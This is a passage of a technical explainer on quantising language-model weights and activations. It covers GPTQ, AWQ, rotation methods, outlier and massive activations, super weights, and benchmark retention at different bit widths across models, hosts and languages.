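| 80° | 1.4% |
| 89° | 14% |

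These angles are only illustrations, but the measured scores follow the same trend. In all six models Chen and colleagues tested, relative errors were generally larger for lower-ranked tokens.

A small percentage change in a token's score doesn't guarantee a small change in its probability, because softmax depends on the differences between scores. The change in a token's log-probability is roughly the change in its score minus the probability-weighted average change in all scores. A very likely token dominates that average, so most of its own change cancels out. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and its score rises by 0.5 while the others stay the same, its log-probability rises by only 0.04, and that of every other token falls by 0.46. This cancellation makes any confident prediction less sensitive to changes in the top token's score, whatever the geometry of the LM head.

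### What reaches the prediction

Chen and colleagues measured the combined result on web pages (C4), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and maths problems with their solutions (GSM8K).

| Text | Increase in loss | KL divergence | Token flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.019 (0.7%) | 0.045 nats | 10.7% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.034 (1.5%) | 0.090 nats | 12.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.040 (3.3%) | 0.079 nats | 8.3% |

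Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Most of that came from a 2.37-point drop on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Two of the other scores rose slightly. Even the WinoGrande drop, the largest, is uncertain because each WinoGrande score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points.

Top-ranked tokens are the most stable, but the top token still changes in about one prediction in ten, because a very small change can make nearly tied tokens swap places. On average, between 84% and 89% of the original model's top ten tokens were still in the quantised model's top ten.

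These results cover one prediction at a time, because teacher forcing gave both models the same preceding text, even on the maths problems. The cancellation between blocks limits the error within a single pass through the network, but we can't tell from it what happens once the two models start writing different text.

### Flat regions of the loss

An older explanation looks at the loss as a function of the weights. Training moves the weights towards a low point, and if the loss is nearly flat around it, small changes to the weights barely matter. For a single weight near a minimum,

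increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in weight)²

where the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards. Halving the rounding error cuts the increase in loss to a quarter, and so does making the region four times flatter.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, extend this to a whole model:

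quantised perplexity ≈ original perplexity + sum over layers of (layer's constant × squared relative weight error)

A layer's constant measures how sensitive perplexity is to errors in that layer, and it doesn't depend on the rounding method. The result assumes that the original weights are at a local minimum and that the errors are small. It also assumes that the curvature is about the same in every direction within a layer and that layers don't interact. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the result's predictions were accurate down to about 3 bits and failed below that. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) adds that the result links perplexity to the error in each layer's weights and doesn't generally extend to the error in the layer's output.

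This is a more careful version of the argument that close weights give close predictions. Weight error still matters, but how much it matters is determined by the layer constants, which depend on the trained network. The comparison with a random network doesn't contradict the theorem, because random weights aren't at a minimum of the loss. The theorem also doesn't explain why the constants of trained networks are small enough for 4-bit rounding to work.

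The best evidence for the role of flatness comes from Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They trained models with 160 million weights and tracked curvature and quantisation error. The learning rate sets the size of training's corrections to the weights. While it was constant, overall curvature stayed fairly steady, but when it fell near the end of training, curvature and quantisation error both rose sharply.

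The study also compared models trained at different learning rates. At higher rates, 4-bit rounding moved the weights further from their original values but raised the loss less. The loss surface around those weights was flatter, which may explain the smaller increase, but the study doesn't prove this, since changing the learning rate changes other things about a network too.

In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) argues that flatness isn't enough. Armstrong rounded the weights of 154 versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model, saved at different points in its training. Between steps 70,000 and 143,000, the model's perplexity before rounding rose only from 33.7 to 35.3. But the increase caused by 4-bit rounding grew from 11% to 517%, while the increase caused by 8-bit rounding stayed below 1%. Armstrong concludes that the weights had drifted into positions that fit the coarse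 4-bit grid poorly.

The 8-bit result is weaker evidence against flatness than it looks. The steps of an 8-bit grid are about 17 times smaller than those of a 4-bit grid, so the curvature formula predicts an increase in loss nearly 290 times smaller. The 517% increase in perplexity at 4 bits is an increase in loss of 1.82. Dividing that by 290 and converting back to perplexity gives an increase of about 0.6%. The measured increase was 0.79%, up from 0.11% at step 70,000. Rising curvature could therefore account for much of the pattern, though this check is rough because the two grids shared their scales among different numbers of weights. Armstrong reports no curvature measurements that could settle the question, and studied only one small model.

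Curvature and opposition between errors may partly describe the same behaviour. If later blocks cancel much of the error from a rounded weight, the loss will change less when that weight moves, which means lower curvature. But neither Chen and colleagues nor Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured both, so it isn't known whether flatter models have stronger opposition. Flatness also concerns only the average loss, which can stay the same while individual predictions change.

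## Which weights and activations need accuracy

Two weight errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the inputs. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the error in that output is the sum of each input times its weight's error. This sum equals the length of the weight error, treated as a vector, times the component of the input vector that lies along it. Squaring it and averaging over many inputs gives

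mean squared output error = (length of weight error)² × mean square of the input's component along the error

The effect of a weight error on a layer's output depends on the error's size and direction. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal. Weight errors of +0.1 and +0.1 shift the output by 0.2 times the input, while errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel completely, although both pairs have the same overall size. In a real layer, the inputs vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Weight errors along the directions with little variation have little effect on the output.

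If the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, the mean squared error in the output is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's squared error times the mean square of its input. The same weight error therefore adds 100 times as much to the total if its input is ten times as large. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, use this simplified formula to decide which parts of a model get more bits. It ignores that errors in weights with correlated inputs can cancel.

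### GPTQ: later weights absorb earlier errors

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses this cancellation. The method first runs sample text through the model and records the average product of each pair of inputs to a layer. These averages show which inputs tend to rise and fall together. It then rounds the first weight in a row, shifts the remaining weights by the amounts that best restore the original output on the sample text, rounds the second weight from its shifted value, and continues to the end of the row.

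Two weights of 0.4 that always receive equal inputs act as a single weight of 0.8. If weights must be whole numbers, plain rounding turns both into 0, and their output vanishes. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but adds the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The combined weight is then off by 0.2 instead of 0.8, even though the second weight is further from its original value than under plain rounding, with an error of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

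GPTQ's formula inverts the table of average products, which is impossible if two inputs are exactly equal. The method therefore adds 1% of the average diagonal entry to each number on the table's diagonal. In the example, this reduces the shift from 0.4 to 0.396, and the second weight still rounds to 1. If the two inputs were unrelated, the second weight wouldn't move.

When the last weights in a row are rounded, few others remain that can be adjusted to offset their errors. An earlier method reduced this problem by choosing the best weight to round next, separately for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well in large layers and lets all rows share the most demanding calculations. This allowed them to compress a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single graphics chip.

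The sample text may not resemble what the model processes later. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case by giving GPTQ random punctuation instead of ordinary text. At 4 bits, this clearly harmed OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022. Five other models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, did about as well as they did with ordinary text.

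### AWQ: smaller errors where inputs are large

To find which weights matter most, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, first rounded OPT-6.7B's weights to 3 bits but kept 1% of its channels in 16 bits. A channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input.

| Version of OPT-6.7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.86 |
| All weights in 3 bits | 23.54 |
| 1% of channels in 16 bits, chosen at random | 24.23 |
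| 1% in 16 bits, chosen for large weights | 22.37 |
| 1% in 16 bits, chosen for large activations | 11.39 |

Choosing which channels to protect by the size of their weights was hardly better than choosing at random. The channels worth protecting were those with large inputs, as the formula for unrelated inputs predicts.

Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies their weights by a factor greater than 1 before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor when the model runs. These two changes would cancel exactly if the weights weren't rounded. Scaling normally leaves the gap between rounding levels unchanged, so the rounding error stays about the same size but is multiplied by a smaller input.

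In the block of 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07, the step is 0.071 and 0.12 rounds to 0.143. Doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.214. The input to that weight is halved to compensate, so the result is the same as using a weight of 0.107, and the error falls from 0.023 to 0.013. Too large a factor makes the other weights less accurate, though. Multiplying by 8 would turn 0.12 into 0.96, the largest value in the block, and nearly double the step for the other weights.

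The same trade-off appeared in OPT-6.7B. With every weight in 3 bits, scaling the important 1% of channels by 2 lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, but scaling them by 4 lowered it only to 12.36. AWQ therefore tries several powers between 0 and 1, sets each channel's factor to its average activation size raised to that power, and keeps the power that gives the smallest error in the layer's output. Software can usually build the division into the preceding operation, so it takes no extra time.

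### One large value in a block

A large value can make the other values in its block less accurate, whether or not the large value itself matters. For example, a single 5.0 in the four-weight block makes the step so coarse that the three smallest weights round to zero.

Activations usually have more extreme outliers than weights do. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found about 150,000 outlier activations per text sequence in a model with 6.7 billion weights, concentrated in just 6 dimensions of the hidden state. Plain 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-weight model from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than the 8-bit version of the smaller model. Using a separate scale for each token's activations and each column of weights lowered the perplexity only to 16.48, because the outliers appear at most tokens and nearly every token's scale still has to cover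 them. Perplexity returned to 12.45 when the researchers also kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits.

SmoothQuant avoids mixing 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic by dividing the outlier activations by a factor and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor, much as AWQ does. *DFRot* (2024) objects that this only moves the outliers from the activations to the weights.

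### Rotation

Rotating a vector spreads an outlier over all its coordinates. A layer's output is a dot product of inputs and weights, which doesn't change if both vectors rotate the same way. Software can therefore rotate both, round the results, and get nearly the same output.

Suppose a layer's inputs are 1, −1, 20 and 2. On a symmetric 4-bit integer grid, the step is 2.86 and the inputs round to 0, 0, 20 and 2.86. A Hadamard rotation replaces the inputs with four half-sums, each with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. These are 11, 10, −11 and −8, so the step shrinks to 1.57. Rounding them and rotating back gives 0.79, −0.79, 19.64 and 2.36. The outlier is slightly less accurate, but 1 and −1 no longer round to zero, and the total squared error is about an eighth as large.

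*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a whole transformer by changing the matrices that write to the hidden state so that they rotate it, and the matrices that read from it so that they undo the rotation. Both changes are stored in the weights, so they add no work when the model runs. Before each block, the transformer divides the hidden state by its length, which rotation doesn't change. If this step also scales individual coordinates, those scaling factors have to be moved into the weights before the rotation is applied.

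Some rotations inside a block have to happen while the model runs. In the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, the model multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate before applying the last matrix, the down-projection. Rotating the vectors before multiplying them would change the result, so QuaRot rotates their product. Attention keys also need a rotation at run time, because the model adds information about each token's position after computing them. Hadamard rotations are fast enough for this because they take about d × log₂ d operations for d coordinates, compared with d² for multiplying by an ordinary matrix.

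The choice of rotation can greatly affect a quantised model's accuracy. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best scored 13 points higher than the worst on reasoning tests. Random Hadamard rotations were better on average but still differed by up to 6 points. SpinQuant instead learns a rotation, adjusting the matrix in small steps that reduce the quantised model's loss while keeping it a rotation. The original weights stay fixed, so without rounding the model's output would be the same for any rotation it learns.

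### Numbers a model can't lose

Researchers have found that a few outlier values are essential to the model. They usually test this by setting the outliers to zero and comparing the damage with that from zeroing ordinary values. Dettmers and colleagues found that removing the outlier dimensions worsened perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing as many random dimensions worsened it by about 0.1%.

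In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already found something similar in BERT. The normalisation weights, which rescale and shift each coordinate after a layer, are unusually large in two dimensions of BERT-base's hidden state. Zeroing these large weights in all 12 layers changed only 48 numbers, well under 0.001% of the model's weights, but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 random normalisation weights raised it only to 2.31. BERT could learn to work without the large weights, though. Removing them before training it for specific tasks lowered scores by at most 2.9 points, compared with up to 44.1 for removing them afterwards.

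Massive activations are even larger and appear at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four among roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions. Neither dimension fits Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier dimension. Setting these four activations to zero cut average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%.

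Such values are hard to handle even with rotation. LLaMA2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so a Hadamard rotation spreads a value of 2,600 into about 41 in every coordinate, which is still 200 times the median. *DuQuant* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) targets the largest values directly. It builds rotations around the dimensions that contain them, shuffles the coordinates so that no block gets too many large values, and rotates again.

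In the most extreme case, a model depends heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one weight in an early down-projection matrix of Llama-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and left accuracy at 69.2%. The "super weight" produces a massive activation that persists through the later blocks. Restoring that activation without the weight brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must have other effects.

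In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the rise in perplexity in all five models where they used Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that it isn't universal. But they chose the weights in those models by size alone, which Yu and colleagues had already shown to be a poor guide, so the models may have super weights elsewhere.

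### Essential but not precise

These experiments set numbers to zero, which is a much larger error than rounding them. They show that the model depends on certain numbers, but not that those numbers must be precise. Sun and colleagues tested the need for precision more directly by replacing the four massive activations with their averages over many texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy barely changed. The largest activation normally varies by about 5.5% from text to text, so rounding it by a few per cent would probably be harmless. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy.

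Compression may do more damage to the numbers stored alongside an outlier than to the outlier itself. Ren and colleagues studied a compression method that reproduced Llama-2-7B's super weight but introduced errors into near-zero weights in the same block, which a massive activation then amplified. The column containing the super weight accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss from compressing the whole model. Storing each weight in four such columns at 16 bits would add only about 0.00003 bits per weight, averaged over the model.

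A model can depend on a single outlier activation channel and still be easy to quantise. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Removing its largest activation channel cut its score on a small set of maths problems from 83% to 0%, while the same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 4 points. Yet rounding the weights to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered LLaDA's maths score by just 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama. The researchers attribute this to LLaDA having fewer other outliers and more redundancy between its layers.

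### Do outliers still matter in newer models?

Much of the early research on outliers used OPT models, which may be unusually fragile. When Paglieri and colleagues applied plain 8-bit rounding to the weights and activations of six models, only OPT-6.7B got noticeably worse. Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and even the larger Command-R 35B were almost unaffected, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

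That result doesn't carry over to 4 bits. LLaMA-2 7B was one of the robust models at 8 bits, but at 4 bits its accuracy varied by 13 points with the choice of rotation. The number format matters too. On an 8-bit integer grid, a value rounds to zero if it is less than 1/254 of the largest value sharing its scale. The threshold is 1/14 on a 4-bit integer grid, about 1/460,000 in FP8 (E4M3), and 1/24 in FP4. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that earlier work on outliers had all used integer formats, and that FP8 could represent the largest known outliers without rescaling.

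Newer models still have extreme values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that exceed the largest number FP16 can hold. In FP16 they become infinities, which can cause both inference and fine-tuning to fail.

### Why outliers form

Massive activations seem to give attention a constant that the standard architecture doesn't provide. Attention weights add up to 1 across the available tokens, even when none is relevant. Sun and colleagues found that most of this attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, which adds a nearly constant vector to attention's output. When they trained models with extra keys and values to supply such a constant, massive activations didn't develop.

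The feed-forward part of an early block creates these massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to the numbers computed just before the down-projection. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel, always in the same position for a given model, controls whether they appear. The feed-forward part multiplies two vectors that both depend on this channel, so their product grows with the square of the channel's value once that value is extreme enough. A few columns of the down-projection matrix then turn this product into massive activations.

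Some other outliers raise the scores of common tokens such as "the". In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found this effect in most of the models they tested. It comes from dimensions of the last layer that are extreme for most inputs. Removing 38 of these dimensions from Qwen-14B cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, but removing such dimensions from OPT-13B and Gemma-9B made almost no difference.

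How a model is trained also affects how many outliers it develops. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found that outlier dimensions depend on the optimisation settings in pre-training and aren't an inevitable result of scale. According to Paglieri and colleagues, that work produced models with up to 50 billion weights that tolerated plain 8-bit rounding of both weights and activations. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) proposes changes to the architecture and the optimiser, and tests them in models with up to 7 billion weights.

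## How few bits are enough after training

Rounding a finished model's weights to 8 bits barely changes its test scores, and rounding them all to 2 bits usually destroys most of its abilities. In between, the result depends on the model's size, the rounding method and the task. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these factors in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. They ran over 800 evaluations of 76 quantised versions of ten models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and they rounded only the weights.

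### Retention from 8 bits to 2

Raw accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is, because a model that has lost every ability still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected from chance:

retention = 100 × (quantised accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Retention is the share of the original model's accuracy above chance that the quantised model keeps. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. If accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, the quantised model has 69% of the original's accuracy but 50% retention. The table shows retention for five sizes of Qwen3 rounded with GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to make up for earlier errors. Tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning count equally towards each figure.

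| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

At 4 bits, the smallest model loses almost a third of its ability and the largest loses 2%. Larger models' advantage grows at 3 bits and disappears at 2. It also seems to extend to models with more than 14 billion weights. In an earlier test that Zhou and colleagues cite, 3-bit GPTQ lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.7% to 59.2%, but lowered the 70-billion-weight version's accuracy only from 79.0% to 77.0%.

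Differences of a point or two in the table could be sampling error. Retention is calculated by dividing by the original model's margin above chance, which magnifies that error. On a two-option test where the original scores 75%, an error of 1.3 points in accuracy becomes about 5 points of retention. Averaging over nine benchmarks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, which probably explains why the 8-bit models appear to beat their originals.

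Retention also measures each model only against its own original. But someone with limited computer memory might be choosing between Qwen3-14B at 4 bits, which takes up 7 GB, and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which takes up 8 GB. With 98.1% retention, Qwen3-14B is very likely the better model.

### Methods and tasks at 3 bits

The rounding method matters much more at 3 bits than at 4. Zhou and colleagues compared plain rounding to the nearest value with GPTQ, AWQ (which scales up weights that have large inputs) and SpQR (which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision).

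| Method | Llama-3-8B, 4 bits | Llama-3-8B, 3 bits | Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | Qwen3-8B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 91.6% | 39.3% | 92.5% | 37.9% |
| AWQ | 90.3% | 73.4% | 95.2% | 82.7% |
| GPTQ | 93.6% | 67.5% | 97.4% | 83.3% |
| SpQR | 98.1% | 88.5% | 97.3% | 91.2% |

(The GPTQ figures for Qwen3-8B differ slightly from those in the previous table because this comparison includes two more benchmarks.) For each model, the best and worst methods are less than 8 points apart at 4 bits and about 50 points apart at 3 bits. AWQ did better than GPTQ on Llama-3-8B but worse on Llama-2-7B. SpQR did best at 3 bits on all six models tested with all four methods, but the comparison slightly favors it because the weights it keeps at higher precision raise its average above 3 bits.

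Models lose knowledge and reasoning before common sense. At 3 bits, Qwen3-1.7B retained 70.2% of its performance on common sense, 39.0% on knowledge and 23.5% on reasoning. For the 14B model, the figures were 93.7%, 83.6% and 86.4%.

The test format may explain part of this gap. All the common-sense tests are multiple-choice, while the other two groups each include a test where the model has to write the exact answer (TriviaQA for knowledge and GSM8K for reasoning). A model can tolerate more error when picking the better of two endings than when writing a correct solution token by token.

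### Weight error, signal and alignment

To explain these differences, Zhou and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of each layer's output, which is the mean square of the original output divided by the mean square of its error. They express it in decibels, so a ratio of 10 is 10 dB and a ratio of 100 is 20 dB. For the error that a layer's own rounding introduces, the ratio splits exactly into three parts:

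signal-to-noise ratio = weight term + signal term − alignment term

The weight term compares the squared length of the weights with that of their rounding error. The signal term measures how strongly the layer's inputs point along the original weights, and the alignment term measures how strongly they point along the rounding error. If the error is a tenth as long as the weights, the weight term is 20 dB. If the inputs' mean square is four times larger along the weights than along the error, the other two terms together add 6 dB. At the total of 26 dB, the output error is about 5% as large as the output.

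Using fewer bits mainly lowers the weight term. Changing the task changes the inputs but not the weight term, because the weights and their errors stay the same. The ratio was lowest on GSM8K's maths problems, mostly because their inputs aligned more closely with the rounding error.

The methods differ in how large their errors are and how closely those errors align with the inputs. AWQ kept the weights fairly close to the originals at 3 bits, but its errors were more aligned with the inputs. GPTQ's main weakness was larger weight errors, which makes sense because it moves some weights further from their original values by design. Plain rounding did badly on both size and alignment.

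Model size also affects what happens to an error after it enters the network. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a simple recurrence for the squared error relative to the squared hidden state:

relative error after a block ≈ gain × relative error before it + new error

A gain above 1 means the block amplifies the error it receives. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the gain stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network, while in the larger ones it was mostly close to 1 or slightly below. Small differences in gain compound, so over 20 blocks a gain of 1.1 would multiply an error by 6.7, while a gain of 0.98 would shrink it by a third. Larger models also tended to introduce less new error in each block.

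This fits the cancellation between blocks that Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen3-32B, since cancellation lowers the gain. But the evidence that signal-to-noise ratio explains the benefit of size is weaker than the evidence that it explains the effect of bit width. When two versions of a model differed only in bit width, the one with the higher ratio also had the higher retention in 98.3% of 177 comparisons. Across model sizes, the ratio and retention agreed in 88–89% of comparisons when the researchers used typical channels, but in only 47.7%, no better than chance, when they pooled all channels. Pooling lets a few very large channels dominate, which is a good reason to avoid it, but the researchers chose typical channels after seeing these results.

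### Downloadable versions of a current model

*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) tested publicly available versions of a newer and larger model. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFBench (following instructions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming tasks for an AI agent). The table includes each file's average number of bits per weight, calculated from its size.

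| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 GB | 16 | Matched the developer's published scores |
| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.4 | Little or no change on GPQA and IFBench |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 4.9 | Little or no change on all three |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | Same on IFBench, slightly lower on GPQA, clearly lower on Terminal-Bench |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | About chance on GPQA |

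The "2-bit" model's file averages 3.1 bits per weight because some parts of the model get more precision than others. That makes it closer to Zhou and colleagues' 3-bit models than to their 2-bit models, which collapsed. The "1-bit" file is closer to their 2-bit models. Compared this way, the two sets of results agree.

Migdał's tests were large enough to detect a collapse but not a small loss. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If the original scores about 90%, comparing two separate runs would detect a gap of about 8 points four times out of five, and would usually miss smaller ones. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, which raises the detectable gap to about 19 points at a pass rate of 70%. Comparing the two versions task by task would make smaller gaps somewhat easier to detect. The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly for most versions, because their maker, Unsloth, has replaced the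 files.

Tests on individual tokens can detect much smaller changes. The download page for another version, *Qwen3.8-27B*, gives its maker's comparison of an 8-bit model with the original at 142,727 positions. The two models had the same most likely token at 96.2% of them. They disagreed at 22.8% of the positions where the original's top tokens were nearly tied, but at only 0.8% of those where the original was confident. Without AWQ's scaling step, that 0.8% would have been 1.45%.

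### One model on many hosts

People who use an open model through a company's servers often don't know how the company has compressed it. OpenRouter sells access to many such companies. Different companies host the same model, and OpenRouter sends each request to one of them (OpenRouter, *Qwen3.8 27B*). OpenRouter also benchmarks the hosts, and *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces its results for 32 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

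On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2%, 27 other hosts scored between 84.1% and 90.0%, and four others scored between 70.5% and 75.6%. On TAU-Bench Airline, which tests whether a model can use software tools to handle airline customers' requests, DeepSeek's service scored 81.3% and the lowest score was 58.4%.

A single run of GPQA Diamond can reliably detect a gap of 8 or 9 points, so the four low scores are unlikely to be due to chance. TAU-Bench Airline has only 50 tasks, so the gap would have to be about 24 points for a single run to detect it reliably. OpenRouter averages its results over 32 days, which reduces the noise by an amount that depends on the number of runs.

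A low score can show that a host's service is worse, but not that quantisation made it worse, because hosts also differ in their other optimisations and in the software that turns a model's text into tool calls. DeepInfra and AtlasCloud offered this model in FP4, according to a separate audit, and scored 89.2% and 88.3% on GPQA. Both scores are within two points of DeepSeek's, so 4-bit weights alone don't explain a drop of 15 points or more. Sail Research scored just 70.8% on GPQA but a fairly typical 75.2% on TAU-Bench. A fault such as cutting off long answers could produce that pattern without any change in precision.

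The audit *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared hosts that advertise different precisions. The developer of GLM 5.2 released the model in FP8, and two of the hosts had rounded it further to FP4. Each host's model attempted 30 hard maths problems three times. The FP8 service solved 88 of 90, and the two FP4 services solved 82 and 85. A sample of 90 separate problems could reliably detect only a drop of about 11 percentage points or more, and repeating the same 30 problems makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The auditors also chose problems that the FP8 service had already solved once, which gave it an advantage.

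A statistical comparison of the output text was more sensitive than a count of solved problems. GLM 5.2's output from both FP4 hosts differed from the FP8 service's output by more than chance would explain. The same test found no difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer had trained it for 4-bit weights. One FP4 host charged 32% less per token for GLM 5.2, but each solved problem cost 11% more, partly because the answers were longer.

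### Uneven losses across languages

An average over English tests can hide larger losses in other languages. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results when translating from English, with the compression format that did best overall.

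| Into | Original | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| French | 80.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | 56.4 | 40.6 |

A COMET point doesn't mean the same thing in every language, so the exact ratios between these losses mean little. But a fall of 16 or 17 points is far larger than any 4-bit change in the table. Some 4-bit losses are large too, as when plain rounding to unevenly spaced 4-bit values (the NF4 format) lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7.7 points translating from Bengali into English, but by only 0.3 from French. The scores come from single runs and aren't always consistent. In the best format, the same model scored higher from Bengali at 2 bits (70.2) than at 4 (68.0).

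Newer small models also lose accuracy unevenly across languages. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models to NF4 and gave the models ten-option questions in eight languages. One Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 4.3 in English and 3.9 in Hindi. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model lost 2.7 points in Arabic and 7.0 in Swahili, but gained 0.2 in English. The benchmark has 658 questions per language, enough to reliably detect a drop of about 8 points. Gemma's Arabic loss is therefore credible, but many of the smaller differences between languages could be noise.

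Quantisation methods often use English sample text to decide which weights matter, which could disadvantage other languages. Marie and Fujita tested this by replacing English samples with Bengali ones. The score for translation into Bengali rose from 44.9 to 48.0 at 2 bits, still far below the original model's 75.6. It didn't change at 4 bits. The choice of sample text can't explain Soualhi's results, because NF4 doesn't use any. Soualhi suggests that rounding damages outlier weights needed to connect languages, but didn't test this.

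Much of the damage seems repairable. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes small trained corrections that reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity at 3 bits in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one of the two models, a single correction for all languages worked about as well on average as a separate one for each, so the languages may share much of the error.

### Facts and long inputs

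The evidence doesn't clearly show the larger loss of rare facts that we would expect if rounding erased the most weakly stored facts first. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation usually reduces recall of facts, especially in smaller models, but the losses were modest and recall occasionally improved.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, had models from 2024 write biographies of 100 people, from very obscure to very well known. Quantization reduced factual accuracy most for the best-known people, by up to 3.7 points. The original models' accuracy on obscure people was already too low to fall much, so this doesn't mean that rare facts are safer.

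Most of the decline came from biographies with no checkable claims, which count as failures. Llama-3.1-70B wrote these for 29% of people before quantisation and 52% after rounding to NF4. The lower score therefore reflects more non-answers at least as much as more false statements.

Long inputs caused much larger losses. Mekala and colleagues hid pieces of information in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and asked the models to find them. Models with 8-bit weights did almost as well as the originals. With 4-bit weights, losses grew with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens the worst method lost an average of 23 points. The activations were still in 16 bits, so these losses came from rounding the weights alone.

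Models again varied widely around the average. In a multilingual version of the task, NF4 lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5-72B's by 0.6. Each result covers 5,200 questions, so chance can't explain the gap. NF4 also lowered accuracy more in widely used languages other than English, by an average of 14 points, than in less-used ones, where the average drop was 8.4 points.

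### Confidence and refusals

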